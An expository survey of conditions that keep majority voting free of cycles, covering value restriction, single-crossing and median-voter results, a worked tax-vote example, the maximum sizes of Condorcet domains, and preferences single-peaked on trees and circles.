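Writers in this field often describe a condition as necessary and sufficient for transitive majorities, but only "sufficient" has its usual meaning. Jain calls this kind of necessity "Inada-type" and warns that it is not logical necessity. A condition on the set of rankings from which every voter may freely choose is Inada-type necessary if, whenever a set violates it, at least one assignment of voters to rankings in the set makes the majority relation intransitive. Other assignments may still make it transitive.

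For strict rankings and an odd number of voters, at least three, value restriction is necessary in this sense. Elkind and colleagues prove it by assigning rankings to voters so that the majority preference is cyclic. If a set violates value restriction, it contains three rankings that order some triple as abc, bca and cab. They give one voter the cab ranking and divide the others equally between abc and bca. With 13 voters, six have abc, six have bca and one has cab. Then a beats b by seven votes to six, b beats c by twelve to one, and c beats a by seven to six. The two larger groups split evenly on a against b and on c against a, so the single cab voter decides both comparisons and completes the cycle.

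When ties are allowed, the necessary and sufficient condition for transitivity depends on the number of voters. According to Jain, the condition is extremal restriction on every triple when the number of voters is even, and a weaker condition when it is odd. Quasi-transitivity has separate necessary and sufficient conditions for three voters, for four, and for five or more. Sen and Pattanaik's result does not fix the number of voters. If every triple satisfies value restriction, limited agreement or extremal restriction, the voters have a best alternative in every subset. If some triple violates all three conditions, some electorate with rankings from the permitted set has no best alternative in that triple.

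These theorems are therefore useful when we know which rankings are possible but not how many voters will hold each one. They cannot settle whether a particular set of ballots contains a cycle, because a logically necessary and sufficient condition for a single profile has to take those numbers into account. Jain writes that majority rule is the only voting method for which the exact set of transitive profiles is known. Jain's *The Method of Majority Decision* (2022) gives the conditions for single profiles and derives the Inada-type results as corollaries.

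### Counting voters as well as rankings

Gaertner (2009) distinguishes restrictions that exclude certain rankings, either outright or when others are present, from conditions that allow every ranking but limit how voters are distributed over them. The distinction matters because majority rule can be transitive even when value restriction fails. Suppose that five of 13 voters rank the alternatives abc, three bca, three cab and two acb. All three rankings of the Condorcet cycle occur, so the profile is not value-restricted. But a beats b by ten votes to three, b beats c by eight to five and a beats c by seven to six, so the majority ranking is abc.

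Two voters with opposite rankings cancel each other out in every pairwise vote, so removing both doesn't change any majority margin. The opposite of bca is acb, and we can remove two such pairs.

| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 5 | cba | 0 | 5 abc |
| bca | 3 | acb | 2 | 1 bca |
| cab | 3 | bac | 0 | 3 cab |

The nine remaining voters still hold the three cyclic rankings, but five of them have the ranking abc. These five are a majority and agree on every pair, so the majority ranking is abc.

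The same method gives an exact test for any profile with strict rankings and odd n. On each triple, voters with opposite rankings cancel in pairs until at most one ranking from each opposite pair is left. If the remaining rankings satisfy a never condition, Sen's theorem applies to the remaining voters, and the triple has no cycle. Otherwise three rankings remain, and they form a Condorcet pattern such as abc, bca and cab. Let p, q and r be the numbers of voters who hold them. Then a beats b if p + r exceeds q, b beats c if p + q exceeds r, and c beats a if q + r exceeds p. A cycle occurs when all three inequalities hold, that is, when no ranking has more than half of the remaining voters. Elsholtz and List prove this condition in a slightly different form and credit an earlier version to Miller.

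A single voter can turn the profile of 13 voters into a cycle by changing her ranking. If one of the five abc voters switches to bca, the numbers left after cancelling are four, two and three, and none of these is more than half of nine. Alternative a still beats b by nine votes to four, and b still beats c by eight to five, but c now beats a by seven to six. If all the voters' rankings come from a value-restricted set, they can switch between rankings in that set without producing a cycle.

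*General concepts of value restriction and preference majority* (Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman, 2003) names the two ways of avoiding a cycle. Net value restriction means that a never condition holds on the triple after cancelling, and a net preference majority means that one ranking has more than half of what remains. Regenwetter and Grofman had earlier shown that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for transitive majorities when preferences are strict rankings. They stated the conditions in terms of probabilities, so the result applies to shares of a population as well as to counts of ballots.

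The 2003 paper examines how much of the result holds when individual preferences can be any binary relation, including one that has ties or is intransitive. Neither condition is then necessary in general. Net value restriction still makes the strict part of the majority relation transitive, but ties can make the whole relation intransitive. A net majority guarantees transitivity only if the preference held by that majority is itself a ranking, with ties allowed. If most people held the same cyclic preference, a majority vote would reproduce the cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues also found transitive majorities without value restriction in four sets of American election survey data.

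The exact condition depends on how many voters hold each ranking. Elsholtz and List call a condition simple if it depends only on which rankings occur in the profile, and they suspect that Sen's value restriction is the most general simple condition that prevents cycles. This is easy to confirm for electorates of unlimited size. Suppose the rankings that occur include abc, bca and cab on some triple. Give each of these three the same large number of voters and every other ranking that occurs one voter, choosing the large number so that the total is odd. The three large groups then produce a cycle that the other voters are too few to reverse.

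In a small electorate of known size, majorities can be guaranteed to be transitive even when the profile satisfies none of the never conditions. If seven voters hold all six rankings of three alternatives between them, one ranking has two voters and each of the others has one. The three pairs of opposite rankings cancel, leaving the seventh voter's ranking as the majority ranking.

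## Single-crossing preferences and the representative voter

A never condition limits how voters may rank three particular alternatives. The single-crossing property instead requires an ordering of the voters in which, for any two alternatives, support switches from one to the other at most once. The same ordering must work for every pair, though the switching point may differ. If voters can be indifferent, those who are indifferent between two alternatives must come between those who prefer one and those who prefer the other.

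For example, four voters with the rankings abc, acb, cab and cba are in a single-crossing order. Support switches from b to c after the first voter, from a to c after the second and from a to b after the third.

The single-crossing property comes from the economics of taxation. In 1971 James Mirrlees compared people who differ in earning ability, and the name comes from models like his, in which the indifference curves of any two people cross only once. Kevin Roberts used a related condition in 1977 to study voting on income taxes. In 1978 Jean-Michel Grandmont described "intermediate" preferences, where a voter between two others shares every preference on which those two agree. Around 1990 Paul Rothstein stated the condition directly for an ordered list of voters and named it order restriction. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that the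 conditions in this literature all imply, or are equivalent to, one general version that uses only people's rankings and not the strength of their preferences.

### The representative voter theorem

Suppose n is odd and the voters are in a single-crossing order. By Rothstein's theorem, the majority relation is identical to the ranking of the median voter, who is in position (n+1)/2.

To prove it, take any two alternatives a and b, and suppose the median voter prefers a. All the voters who prefer b are on the same side of her, so there are at most (n−1)/2 of them, and a wins. Since this is true of every pair, the majority ranking is the same as hers, so it is transitive and her favourite is the Condorcet winner. The theorem still holds when the voters are arranged in a tree instead of a line.

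With single-crossing preferences, the same voter is decisive on every pair of alternatives, so the group could let her settle every pairwise vote without changing any result. In Black's theorem, however, the median voter can change when an alternative drops out.

If n is even, there are two middle voters. An alternative a beats b exactly when both of them prefer a to b, and the vote is tied when they disagree. The outright wins are therefore always transitive. The profile bac, bac, cba, cba has two ties because its middle voters agree only that b is better than a. The favourites of the two middle voters are always weak Condorcet winners.

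Puppe and Slinko (2018), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, showed that the only sets of rankings that guarantee a representative voter for every odd electorate are the single-crossing sets and certain sets of four rankings, such as bac, bca, cab and acb. In their proof, two rankings in a set are neighbours if no other ranking in the set lies between them in Grandmont's sense. Suppose that a ranking has three neighbours and that three voters each hold a different one. The majority ranking is then the one in the centre, which none of the three voters holds. So in a set that guarantees a representative voter, each ranking has at most two neighbours, and the set forms a line or a ring. The lines are the single-crossing sets, and the only rings that guarantee a representative voter have four members.

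### A vote on redistribution

Suppose that five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 130 vote on a flat income tax, whose proceeds are shared equally among them. The mean income is 50, so a tax rate of t collects 50t per person. A share t/2 of this is lost, so each person gets back 50(t − t²/2). Someone with income y ends up with (1 − t)y + 50(t − t²/2). At a rate of 40%, the tax collects 20 per person, of which 4 is lost, and a person who earns 30 ends up with 18 + 16 = 34.

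Raising the tax rate from s to t costs this person an extra (t − s)y in tax and gives her an extra 50(t − s)(1 − (t + s)/2) in return. She therefore prefers the higher rate exactly when her income y is below 50(1 − (t + s)/2). This cut-off depends only on the two rates, so the preference between any two rates switches once as income rises, from the higher rate to the lower.

| Vote between | Cut-off income | For the higher rate | For the lower rate | Winner |
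|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 0% | 40 | 10, 20, 30 | 60, 130 | 40% |
| 40% and 20% | 35 | 10, 20, 30 | 60, 130 | 40% |
| 60% and 40% | 25 | 10, 20 | 30, 60, 130 | 40% |
| 100% and 40% | 15 | 10 | 20, 30, 60, 130 | 40% |
| 70% and 20% | 27.5 | 10, 20 | 30, 60, 130 | 20% |

The favourite rate of a person with income y is 1 − y/50, or zero if she earns more than the mean. The five favourites are 80%, 60%, 40%, 0% and 0%, and the median earner's choice, 40%, wins.

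Each person's payoff has a single peak here, so Black's theorem also selects 40%. But the theorem does not settle the vote between 20% and 70%, because these rates lie on opposite sides of the median peak. Single-crossing settles it through the median earner, who ends up with 33 at a rate of 20% and 31.75 at 70%, so a majority prefers 20%.

The outcome depends on the median income relative to the mean. If the richest person's income rose to 180, the mean would be 60 and the median earner would want a rate of 50%. The outcome also depends on who votes. If the two poorest people did not vote, the median voter would be the person who earns 60, and there would be no tax.

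### Single-crossing without single peaks

The cut-off argument uses only one fact about the refund, which is that everyone receives the same amount. How the refund varies with the tax rate doesn't matter. Suppose, for example, that running the tax costs a further 3 per person at any rate above zero, and that the choice is between a = 0%, b = 10% and c = 40%. The five people would end up with these amounts:

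| Income | a: 0% | b: 10% | c: 40% | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.75 | 19 | cba |
| 20 | 20 | 19.75 | 25 | cab |
| 30 | 30 | 28.75 | 31 | cab |
| 60 | 60 | 55.75 | 49 | abc |
| 130 | 130 | 118.75 | 91 | abc |

The people who earn 20 and 30 rank a substantial tax first, no tax second, and a small tax that barely pays for itself last. Each of the three rates is now someone's last choice, so the profile is not single-peaked on any axis. It is still single-crossing, and the majority ranking is the median earner's, cab. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, notes that economists have found non-single-peaked preferences in majority voting over taxes that distort behaviour.

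Conversely, the single-peaked profile abcd, bcda, cbad cannot be single-crossing, because none of its voters holds the majority ranking. A direct check also shows that none of them can stand in the middle, since only the abcd voter prefers a to c, only the bcda voter prefers d to a, and only the cbad voter prefers c to b. In the earlier example of abcd, abdc, bacd and badc, the voters disagree independently about a and b and about c and d, so arranging them takes two dimensions.

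If every alternative is some voter's favourite, a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked, with the first voter's ranking as an axis. To prove this, suppose that the first voter ranks some three alternatives in the order a, b, c, and that a later voter, w, prefers both a and c to b. By assumption, some voter u has b as her favourite.

- On a and b, u disagrees with both the first voter and w. So u cannot stand between them and must come after w.
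- On b and c, w disagrees with both the first voter and u. So w cannot stand between them, which is a contradiction.

In the last tax example, no income would make 10% a person's favourite rate, because she would have to earn less than 17.5 to prefer it to 0% and more than 37.5 to prefer it to 40%.

Conversely, Elkind and colleagues also report that any profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing can be extended, by adding voters, to a single-crossing profile in which every alternative is someone's favourite.

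### How many rankings can occur

A single-crossing profile with m alternatives contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. Whenever the ranking changes from one voter to the next in the single-crossing order, the preference between at least one pair of alternatives reverses. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs can reverse only once, so the ranking can change at most m(m − 1)/2 times.

A single-crossing profile on five alternatives can contain at most eleven different rankings. One way to reach this limit is to start with abcde and move a down one place at a time until it is last, then move b down until it is just above a, and so on until the order is edcba, which takes ten steps. By comparison, 16 rankings are single-peaked on a given axis. With ten alternatives, the numbers are 46 and 512.

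Puppe and Slinko point out that every maximal single-crossing set, meaning one to which no ranking can be added without losing the property, reaches this limit and runs from some ranking to its exact reverse. The two end rankings don't determine the ones in between. For example, (abc, acb, cab, cba) and (abc, bac, bca, cba) are both maximal.

A single-crossing profile restricts the order of its voters much more than a single-peaked profile restricts its axis. If all the rankings are different, the order is unique up to reversal, and a fast algorithm can find it. The first voter disagrees with the second on some pair of alternatives, and therefore with every later voter too. Since she is alone on that pair, she must be at one end of any single-crossing order. Elkind and colleagues extend this argument to the remaining voters.

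### Saporiti's theorem on honest voting

The representative voter theorem assumes that people vote honestly. Their incentive to do so depends on which false ballots they could submit. If everyone's place in the order is public, as it might be with income, and each ballot has to fit that place, the group can adopt the median voter's favourite. Nobody then gains by lying, because the median voter gets what she wants and nobody else can change who the median voter is.

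Saporiti studies a more demanding case, in which every voter may report any ranking in a maximal single-crossing set that everyone knows. He shows that a rule is anonymous, strategyproof and unanimous (an alternative wins if it is everyone's favourite) exactly when it chooses the median of the n reported favourites and the positions of n − 1 phantom voters, each placed at an alternative that some ranking in the set puts first. In Moulin's theorem for single-peaked preferences, the phantoms can be anywhere on the axis.

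Saporiti shows why the restriction is necessary with the set abc, acb, cab, cba, in which no ranking puts b first. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, acb and cba, and the two phantoms stand at b and c. The five values are a, a, b, c and c, so b wins. But b is the second voter's last choice. If she reports cba instead, the values become a, b, c, c and c, and c wins.

If the phantoms do meet the condition, the winner x is always the favourite in some ranking R of the set. If the alternatives are ordered as in the leftmost ranking, voters further to the right are more inclined to prefer the right-hand member of any pair. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of x cannot gain by moving the outcome right, to some y. She stands to the left of R, because she prefers her own favourite to x and x is first in R. If she preferred y to x, everyone to her right would too, so y would be above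 x in R, which contradicts x being first. So only voters whose favourites are already to the right of x might want to move the outcome right, and no false report by them can push the median further that way. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, and it also rules out gains by groups of voters acting together.

Saporiti also proves that any strategyproof rule on such a set can depend only on the voters' favourites. Black's median rule therefore has a counterpart for preferences that need not be single-peaked, although the designer has fewer ways to vary it.

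### When a single trait is enough

On many political questions, the voters have a more obvious order than the options. Saporiti quotes Austen-Smith and Banks on redistribution that narrows the gaps between rich and poor without changing who is richer than whom. The possible distributions of wealth have no natural order, but people can be ordered by their own wealth.

For such an order to be single-crossing, people have to differ in one relevant trait, and the advantage of one option over another has to change steadily in one direction as the trait increases, which economists call increasing differences. In the tax example, the advantage of a higher rate falls as income rises. Saporiti gives another example from work on war. If a strong army would rather make a large territorial concession than accept a high probability of war, a weaker army should prefer the concession too, because it can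 expect less from fighting.

Preferences can still be single-crossing when people differ in more than income. Suppose they also differ in how much they value what the tax pays for, so that person i's benefit at each rate is v_i times a common amount. Her preference between two rates then depends only on her income divided by v_i, and the profile is single-crossing in the order of that ratio. A researcher who ordered people by income alone would see apparent violations, but she could recover the order from the ballots and check how closely it follows income.

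Other differences do cause cycles. Suppose the running cost is still 3 per person and the rates are still 0%, 10% and 40%, but the voters are three people who earn 30, 60 and 60, so the mean income is again 50. One of the two higher earners believes that a community should have some income tax, and having one is worth 15 to her whatever the rate. She values the three rates at 60, 70.75 and 64, so her ranking is bca. The other higher earner has the ranking abc, and the lower earner has cab. These three rankings form a Condorcet cycle, even though the vote is on a single number and the voters agree on all the facts.

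If we treat the believer as a group of her own, preferences are single-crossing within each group, so single-crossing within groups is not enough to prevent a cycle. The economist De Donder has worked out further conditions under which voters divided into such groups have a Condorcet winner.

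## How large a cycle-free set of rankings can be

Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences prevent cycles by excluding most of the possible rankings. Some other sets of rankings also prevent cycles but leave voters more choice. How much more depends on the maximum size of a Condorcet domain, a set of strict rankings from which no odd number of voters can produce a majority cycle. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026) note in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* that the usual reason for seeking large domains is that they give individual voters more freedom.

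### Maximal and maximum domains

A Condorcet domain is maximal if adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible. It is maximum if no Condorcet domain on the same number of alternatives contains more rankings. Every maximum domain is maximal, but a maximal domain can be much smaller than the maximum.

With three alternatives a, b and c, every maximal domain is also as large as possible. By Sen's theorem, each never condition on the three alternatives gives one maximal domain, and each of these domains contains four rankings.

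| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| never first | bac, bca, cab, cba | abc, acb, cab, cba | abc, acb, bac, bca |
| never middle | abc, acb, bca, cba | acb, bac, bca, cab | abc, bac, cab, cba |
| never last | abc, acb, bac, cab | abc, bac, bca, cba | acb, bca, cab, cba |

The three sets in each row differ only in the names of the alternatives, so there are three maximal domains up to relabelling.

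With more alternatives, every triple needs a never condition, and a maximal domain consists of all the rankings that satisfy the chosen conditions. Its size depends on how compatible the conditions on overlapping triples are. Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2023), in *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*, listed every maximal domain on up to seven alternatives. Up to relabelling, there are 31 with four alternatives, 1,362 with five, 256,895 with six and 171,870,480 with seven. Of the 31 with four alternatives, one contains four rankings, four contain seven, twenty-five contain eight, and one contains nine.

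### From 2^(m−1) to Fishburn's scheme

Single-peaked preferences on a fixed axis allow 2^(m−1) rankings of m alternatives. Group-separable preferences allow the same number, because splitting m alternatives down to single ones takes m − 1 splits, and a voter can order the two sides of each split either way. Arrow's version of single-peakedness requires only that every triple contain an alternative no voter ranks last, and the voters need not share an axis. Liversidge (2020), in *Counting Condorcet Domains*, cites a theorem by Arkadii Slinko that every maximal domain of this kind also has exactly 2^(m−1) rankings. According to Markström (2025) in *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains*, such examples led Johnson to conjecture that no Condorcet domain has more than 2^(m−1) rankings.

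Abello and Johnson disproved the conjecture in 1984, though later accounts disagree about the margin. Akello-Egwell and colleagues credit them with domains of at least 3·2^(m−2) − 4 rankings, which for six alternatives is 44 instead of the conjectured maximum of 32. Karpov and colleagues write that the improvement over the conjectured maximum is only an additive constant. In 1992 John Craven, unaware of this work, made the same conjecture. Peter Fishburn answered with a counterexample on five alternatives and then with a general construction, the alternating scheme.

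The scheme numbers the alternatives from 1 to m and looks, in each triple, at the alternative whose number is in the middle. If that number is even, the alternative must never come first in the triple. If it is odd, the alternative must never come last. (Single-peakedness would require "never last" in both cases.) With a, b, c and d as numbers 1 to 4, this gives four conditions:

- b never comes first among a, b and c.
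- b never comes first among a, b and d.
- c never comes last among a, c and d.
- c never comes last among b, c and d.

Nine rankings satisfy all four conditions, one more than the eight that are single-peaked on a given axis. If a voter prefers b to a, the conditions on b require her to rank both c and d above b, which leaves cdba and dcba. If she prefers a to b, the conditions on b hold automatically. In that case, if she also prefers c to d, the conditions on c hold too, which allows abcd, acbd, acdb, cabd, cadb and cdab. If she instead prefers d to c, she must rank c above both a and b, which leaves only dcab.

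Fishburn's domain is larger than the single-peaked domain by a margin that grows with the number of alternatives. For an even number m of alternatives, it has 2^(m−3)(m + 3) − (m − 3/2)·C(m − 2, m/2 − 1) rankings, where C(p, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from p. With eight alternatives this is 352 − 130 = 222, compared with 128 single-peaked rankings.

### The largest known domains

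For four to seven alternatives, every maximum domain is Fishburn's, up to relabelling. Fishburn conjectured this for seven. Galambos and Reiner said they had checked it but gave no details, so the 2022 survey by Elkind and colleagues still listed the maximum as unknown. Akello-Egwell and colleagues settled the question with their enumeration.

| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked on one axis | Fishburn's domain | Largest known domain |
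|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 222 | 224 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 256 | 488 | 492 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |

The figures in the last column are exact maxima up to eight alternatives and lower bounds after that. *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives* (Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis, 2023) proved by computer that the maximum for eight is 224 and that only one domain reaches it, up to relabelling. Trying six never conditions on each of the 56 triples would give more than 10^43 combinations, so the program dropped any partial choice that duplicated another or could no longer lead to a maximal domain.

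Such a search is infeasible for nine or more alternatives, so Karpov and colleagues instead built larger domains out of smaller ones. To construct a domain on m + 1 alternatives, they picked two alternatives, i and j. They placed a large known domain on everything except i and another on everything except j, choosing domains that agreed on all the triples they shared. This left only the m − 1 triples containing both i and j without a condition, and a computer tried the possibilities for those. The method improved the record for every number of alternatives from 9 to 20, but it does not prove that the new domains are the largest possible.

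### How fast the maximum grows

Small cycle-free domains can also be used to build very large ones. Fishburn's replacement scheme, which can be used repeatedly, replaces a single alternative in one domain with the whole of another. For example, take the two rankings ax and xa, and let x stand for b and c in either order. This gives abc, acb, bca and cba, the set in which a never comes in the middle. The scheme never creates a cycle. If exactly two members of a triple are in the substituted block, the third is never between them. Any other triple inherits a never condition from one of the two original domains.

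Combining domains on m and k alternatives in this way produces a domain on m + k − 1 alternatives whose size is the product of the two original sizes. Repeatedly substituting in the record domain on 20 alternatives adds 19 alternatives each time and multiplies the number of rankings by 3,155,366. This is a factor of about 2.198139 per alternative, so the maximum grows at least as fast as 2.198139^m. The previous best lower bound on this growth factor was 2.1973.

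Ran Raz proved in 2000 that the maximum is at most c^m for some constant c. According to *Set Systems and Families of Permutations with Small Traces* (2009), his theorem covers every family of rankings in which each triple lacks at least one of its six possible orders. In a Condorcet domain each triple lacks at least two, and Akello-Egwell and colleagues think that his argument cannot yield a realistic value of c for these domains. They point out that the exact maxima up to eight alternatives all equal 4·5^((m−3)/2), rounded up. If this pattern continued, the growth factor would be √5, about 2.236. For nine alternatives the formula gives 500, but nobody has found a domain with more than 492 rankings.

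The share of all rankings that a Condorcet domain can contain shrinks towards zero as alternatives are added. Adding an mth alternative multiplies the number of rankings by m, whereas the maximum size of a Condorcet domain cannot keep growing by more than a fixed factor per alternative, whatever the exact factor is. With eight alternatives, the largest domain contains one in 180 rankings. With 20, the largest known domain contains about one in 770 billion.

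### Condorcet domains as median graphs

Puppe and Slinko call a cycle-free (Condorcet) domain closed if it contains the majority ranking of every electorate with an odd number of voters who all choose their rankings from it. Every maximal domain is closed, whatever its size, because adding such a majority ranking never makes a cycle possible.

To see this, suppose that n voters from the domain have the majority ranking R, and that R would complete a cycle with two rankings in the domain, P and Q. Say that on some triple P is xyz, Q is yzx and R is zxy. If n voters with ranking P and n with ranking Q join the original n, then y beats z, because all 2n new voters prefer y. The new voters split evenly on the other two pairs, so the original voters decide them, and z beats x and x beats y. This is a cycle among voters from the domain, which contradicts the assumption that the domain is cycle-free.

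A closed domain can be drawn as a graph by joining two rankings whenever no other ranking in the domain shares every preference on which the two agree. Puppe and Slinko prove that this is always a median graph, meaning that for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. They also prove that every finite median graph comes from some closed Condorcet domain.

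For three voters, this median point is the majority ranking. Any preference that two of the voters share is the majority preference, so the majority ranking lies between each pair of voters. Three rankings that form a Condorcet cycle have no median, because a median would have to contain all three cyclic preferences, which is impossible in a ranking.

The argument for larger odd electorates uses, for each pair of alternatives, the set of all rankings in the domain that agree with the majority on that pair. Any two of these sets overlap, because any two majorities share a voter. Each set contains every ranking in the domain that lies between two of its members, and in a median graph, if sets of this kind overlap in pairs, then all of them share at least one ranking. That ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so it is the majority ranking.

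In Fishburn's domain of nine rankings, the graph consists of two squares and two other edges. One edge joins abcd to acbd, a corner of the square acbd, acdb, cadb, cabd. The other joins cadb, in the same square, to cdab, a corner of the square cdab, dcab, dcba, cdba. If three voters hold acdb, cabd and dcba, then cadb lies on a shortest path between each pair of their rankings. It is the majority ranking, although none of the three holds it.

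### Maximal domains that are very small

The graph alone does not show whether a domain is maximal. A single square can be part of a larger domain, as in the last example, but it can also be a maximal domain by itself. The four rankings abcd, bdac, cadb and dcba form such a square. Each triple appears in four different orders, so exactly one never condition holds on it:

- c never comes between a and b.
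- a never comes between b and d.
- d never comes between a and c.
- b never comes between c and d.

Any ranking we add must satisfy all four conditions. If a comes first, b must be above c because c cannot come between a and b, and c must be above d because d cannot come between a and c. This gives abcd. If b, c or d comes first, the same argument gives bdac, cadb or dcba, so no other ranking can be added. In 1981, Raynaud found the first maximal domains with only four rankings, and Danilov and Koshevoy later proved that they exist for every number of alternatives from four up.

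Some single-crossing sets are also maximal Condorcet domains. One consists of abcd, acbd, acdb, adcb, dacb, dcab and dcba, and adding any other ranking would make majority cycles possible. Puppe and Slinko show that a single-crossing set of maximum length is a maximal Condorcet domain exactly when every two consecutive swaps share an alternative. If one step swaps a with b and the next swaps c with d, swapping c with d first gives a ranking that can be added to the set without creating a new order on any triple.

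### What size tells a designer

The number of rankings a domain permits does not show which views voters can express. This matters if the aim is for as few voters as possible to have to misstate their views. In the 224-ranking domain, only four of the eight alternatives ever come first, so a voter whose favourite is one of the other four has to misstate her view. A single-peaked domain has only 128 rankings but allows every alternative to come first. In the record domains for 20 alternatives, at most six ever come first.

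The 224-ranking domain also contains no pair of opposite rankings, so two voters cannot disagree on every pair of alternatives. For eight alternatives, the largest domain with a pair of opposite rankings is Fishburn's, with 222 rankings. In some maximal domains, all rankings agree on the order of some pair of alternatives. Akello-Egwell and colleagues found one with five alternatives and twelve rankings. With seven alternatives, such a domain can have as many as 93 rankings.

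A domain can also be small even if every alternative comes first in some ranking and two of its rankings are opposites. The domain abcd, bdac, cadb, dcba meets both conditions with only four rankings, which form two opposite pairs. It is not connected, so a voter who swaps two neighbouring alternatives always ends up with a ranking outside the domain. By Puppe's theorem, a maximal domain that meets both conditions and is also connected must be single-peaked.

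Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, measure more directly how well a domain covers the possible rankings. For every possible ranking, they count the swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to reach the closest permitted ranking, and they average these counts. They divide the average by m(m − 1)/2, the largest possible distance between two rankings of m alternatives, then double the result and subtract it from 1. The score is 0 for a domain with a single ranking and 1 for the set of all rankings. With three alternatives, each maximal domain excludes two of the six rankings, both one swap away from a permitted one. The average distance is therefore 1/3, the largest possible distance is 3, and the score is 7/9.

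Across all the maximal domains on six alternatives, this score correlated only weakly with size (0.345) and much more strongly with the number of triples that have a never-middle condition (0.714). The highest-scoring domain was a group-separable one in which each voter puts a first or last, then b first or last among the rest, and so on. It has 32 rankings, while the largest domain has 45. With eight alternatives, some group-separable domains with 128 rankings score notably higher than the largest domain, which has 224.

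Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that connectedness may explain part of the difference, because the rankings of a connected domain lie in a smaller region of the space of all rankings. The rankings of the top-scoring domain are spread evenly over the whole space, so a voter with an arbitrary opinion usually finds one closer to her own than she would in a connected domain. But if she changes her mind slightly, she may find no ranking that fits.

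## Preferences arranged on trees, circles and other graphs

A Condorcet domain guarantees a full majority ranking, but a committee choosing one option needs only a majority winner. In *Single-peaked orders on a tree*, the economist Gabrielle Demange (1982) replaced the axis with a tree to find sets of rankings that guarantee a majority winner without necessarily making the whole majority relation transitive.

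Preferences are single-peaked on an axis if each voter's k best alternatives form an unbroken stretch for every k. On a general graph whose points are the alternatives, the k best must instead be connected, meaning that a path along the links joins any two of them without leaving the set. If the graph is a line, this is ordinary single-peakedness. If every alternative is linked to every other, all preferences satisfy the condition.

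### Trees and stars

A tree is a connected graph without cycles, so exactly one path joins any two points. On a tree, connected top sets mean that a voter likes alternatives less and less along every path away from her favourite. Voters might have such preferences about the site of a library if the local roads form a tree. Elkind and colleagues also give a political example, in which it may be hard to say whether an environmental party is further left than a party focused on women's rights. A tree can place the two on separate branches that meet at a more moderate party, and voters may then rank them in either order.

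The tree that allows the most rankings is a star, in which one central alternative is linked to each of the others. A ranking fits a star exactly when it puts the centre first or second, because a voter whose favourite is an outer alternative must rank the centre next. With five alternatives, 48 of the 120 rankings fit a given star, whereas 16 fit a given axis. *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* (Peters, Yu and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to elect committees when preferences fit a tree.

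### Demange's theorem

If the number of voters is odd and their rankings are all single-peaked on the same tree, there is a Condorcet winner. To prove this, hold a majority vote between the two alternatives at the ends of each link. Start at any alternative, and whenever a neighbour beats the current one, move to that neighbour. The walk can't go back across a link, since each link has only one winner, and a tree has no loops that could return it to an earlier alternative. It therefore stops at some alternative c that beats all its neighbours.

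Now take any alternative d that is neither c nor a neighbour of c, and let b be the neighbour of c on the path from c to d. A majority prefers c to b. If one of these voters preferred d to c, she would like b less than both c and d, although b lies between them. Single-peakedness rules this out, so the whole majority prefers c to d. Hence c beats every other alternative.

The proof uses only the majority votes between linked alternatives, so a group that knows the tree can find the winner with m − 1 votes. With ten alternatives, it needs nine votes instead of 45. If n is even, a similar argument shows that a weak Condorcet winner exists. Demange also showed that if we add any other ranking to the set of all rankings that fit a tree, some profile from the enlarged set has no Condorcet winner.

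### Cycles below the winner

The rest of the majority relation can still be cyclic. Suppose a star has centre c and outer alternatives x, y and z, and three voters have the rankings cxyz, cyzx and czxy. Then c beats every other alternative unanimously, while x, y and z form a Condorcet cycle, as in the earlier profile dabc, dbca, dcab. Every tree that is not a line has a point with at least three neighbours, and the same construction works there. Lines are therefore the only trees that guarantee a transitive majority relation.

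If c becomes unavailable, no Condorcet winner remains. So removing an alternative can destroy single-peakedness on a tree, though not on a line. Preferences remain single-peaked on a tree if the removed alternative had only one or two neighbours. If it had two, linking them to each other restores the tree.

### Circles

Some alternatives, such as the hours of the day or the seasons, form a cycle. *Preferences single-peaked on a circle*, a 2020 paper by Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner, introduced a restriction for such cases. A ranking fits a circle if the voter's top k alternatives form an unbroken arc for every k. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) gives the example of people in different time zones choosing a time for a video call. On the circle a, b, c, d, the ranking badc fits, although it is not single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d. The ranking acbd does not fit, because a and c are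 not neighbours.

For m alternatives, m·2^(m−2) rankings are single-peaked on a given circle. Any alternative can come first, and each later choice except the last has two options, one next to each end of the arc already ranked. This gives 40 rankings for five alternatives. For three alternatives it gives all six, so the Condorcet cycle abc, bca, cab is single-peaked on a circle.

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that any pattern of majority wins and losses can arise from some profile of rankings. Peters and Lackner showed that this remains true when every ranking must fit the same circle, whatever its size. The restriction therefore guarantees nothing about the majority relation, which need not fit the circle even when it is transitive.

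Black's theorem applies again if all voters agree on the worst alternative, because cutting the circle next to that alternative produces a line on which every ranking is single-peaked. For example, colleagues choosing a meeting time can rely on the theorem if they live in one city and all rank 4 a.m. last, but not if they are spread around the world.

Circles can also describe some groups that a line cannot. If a ranking fits a circle, so does its reverse, because the complement of an arc is an arc. For example, if a town must place a school along a road, residents who want it as close as possible have single-peaked preferences, and those who want it as far away as possible have single-caved ones. Joining the ends of the road gives a circle that fits both.

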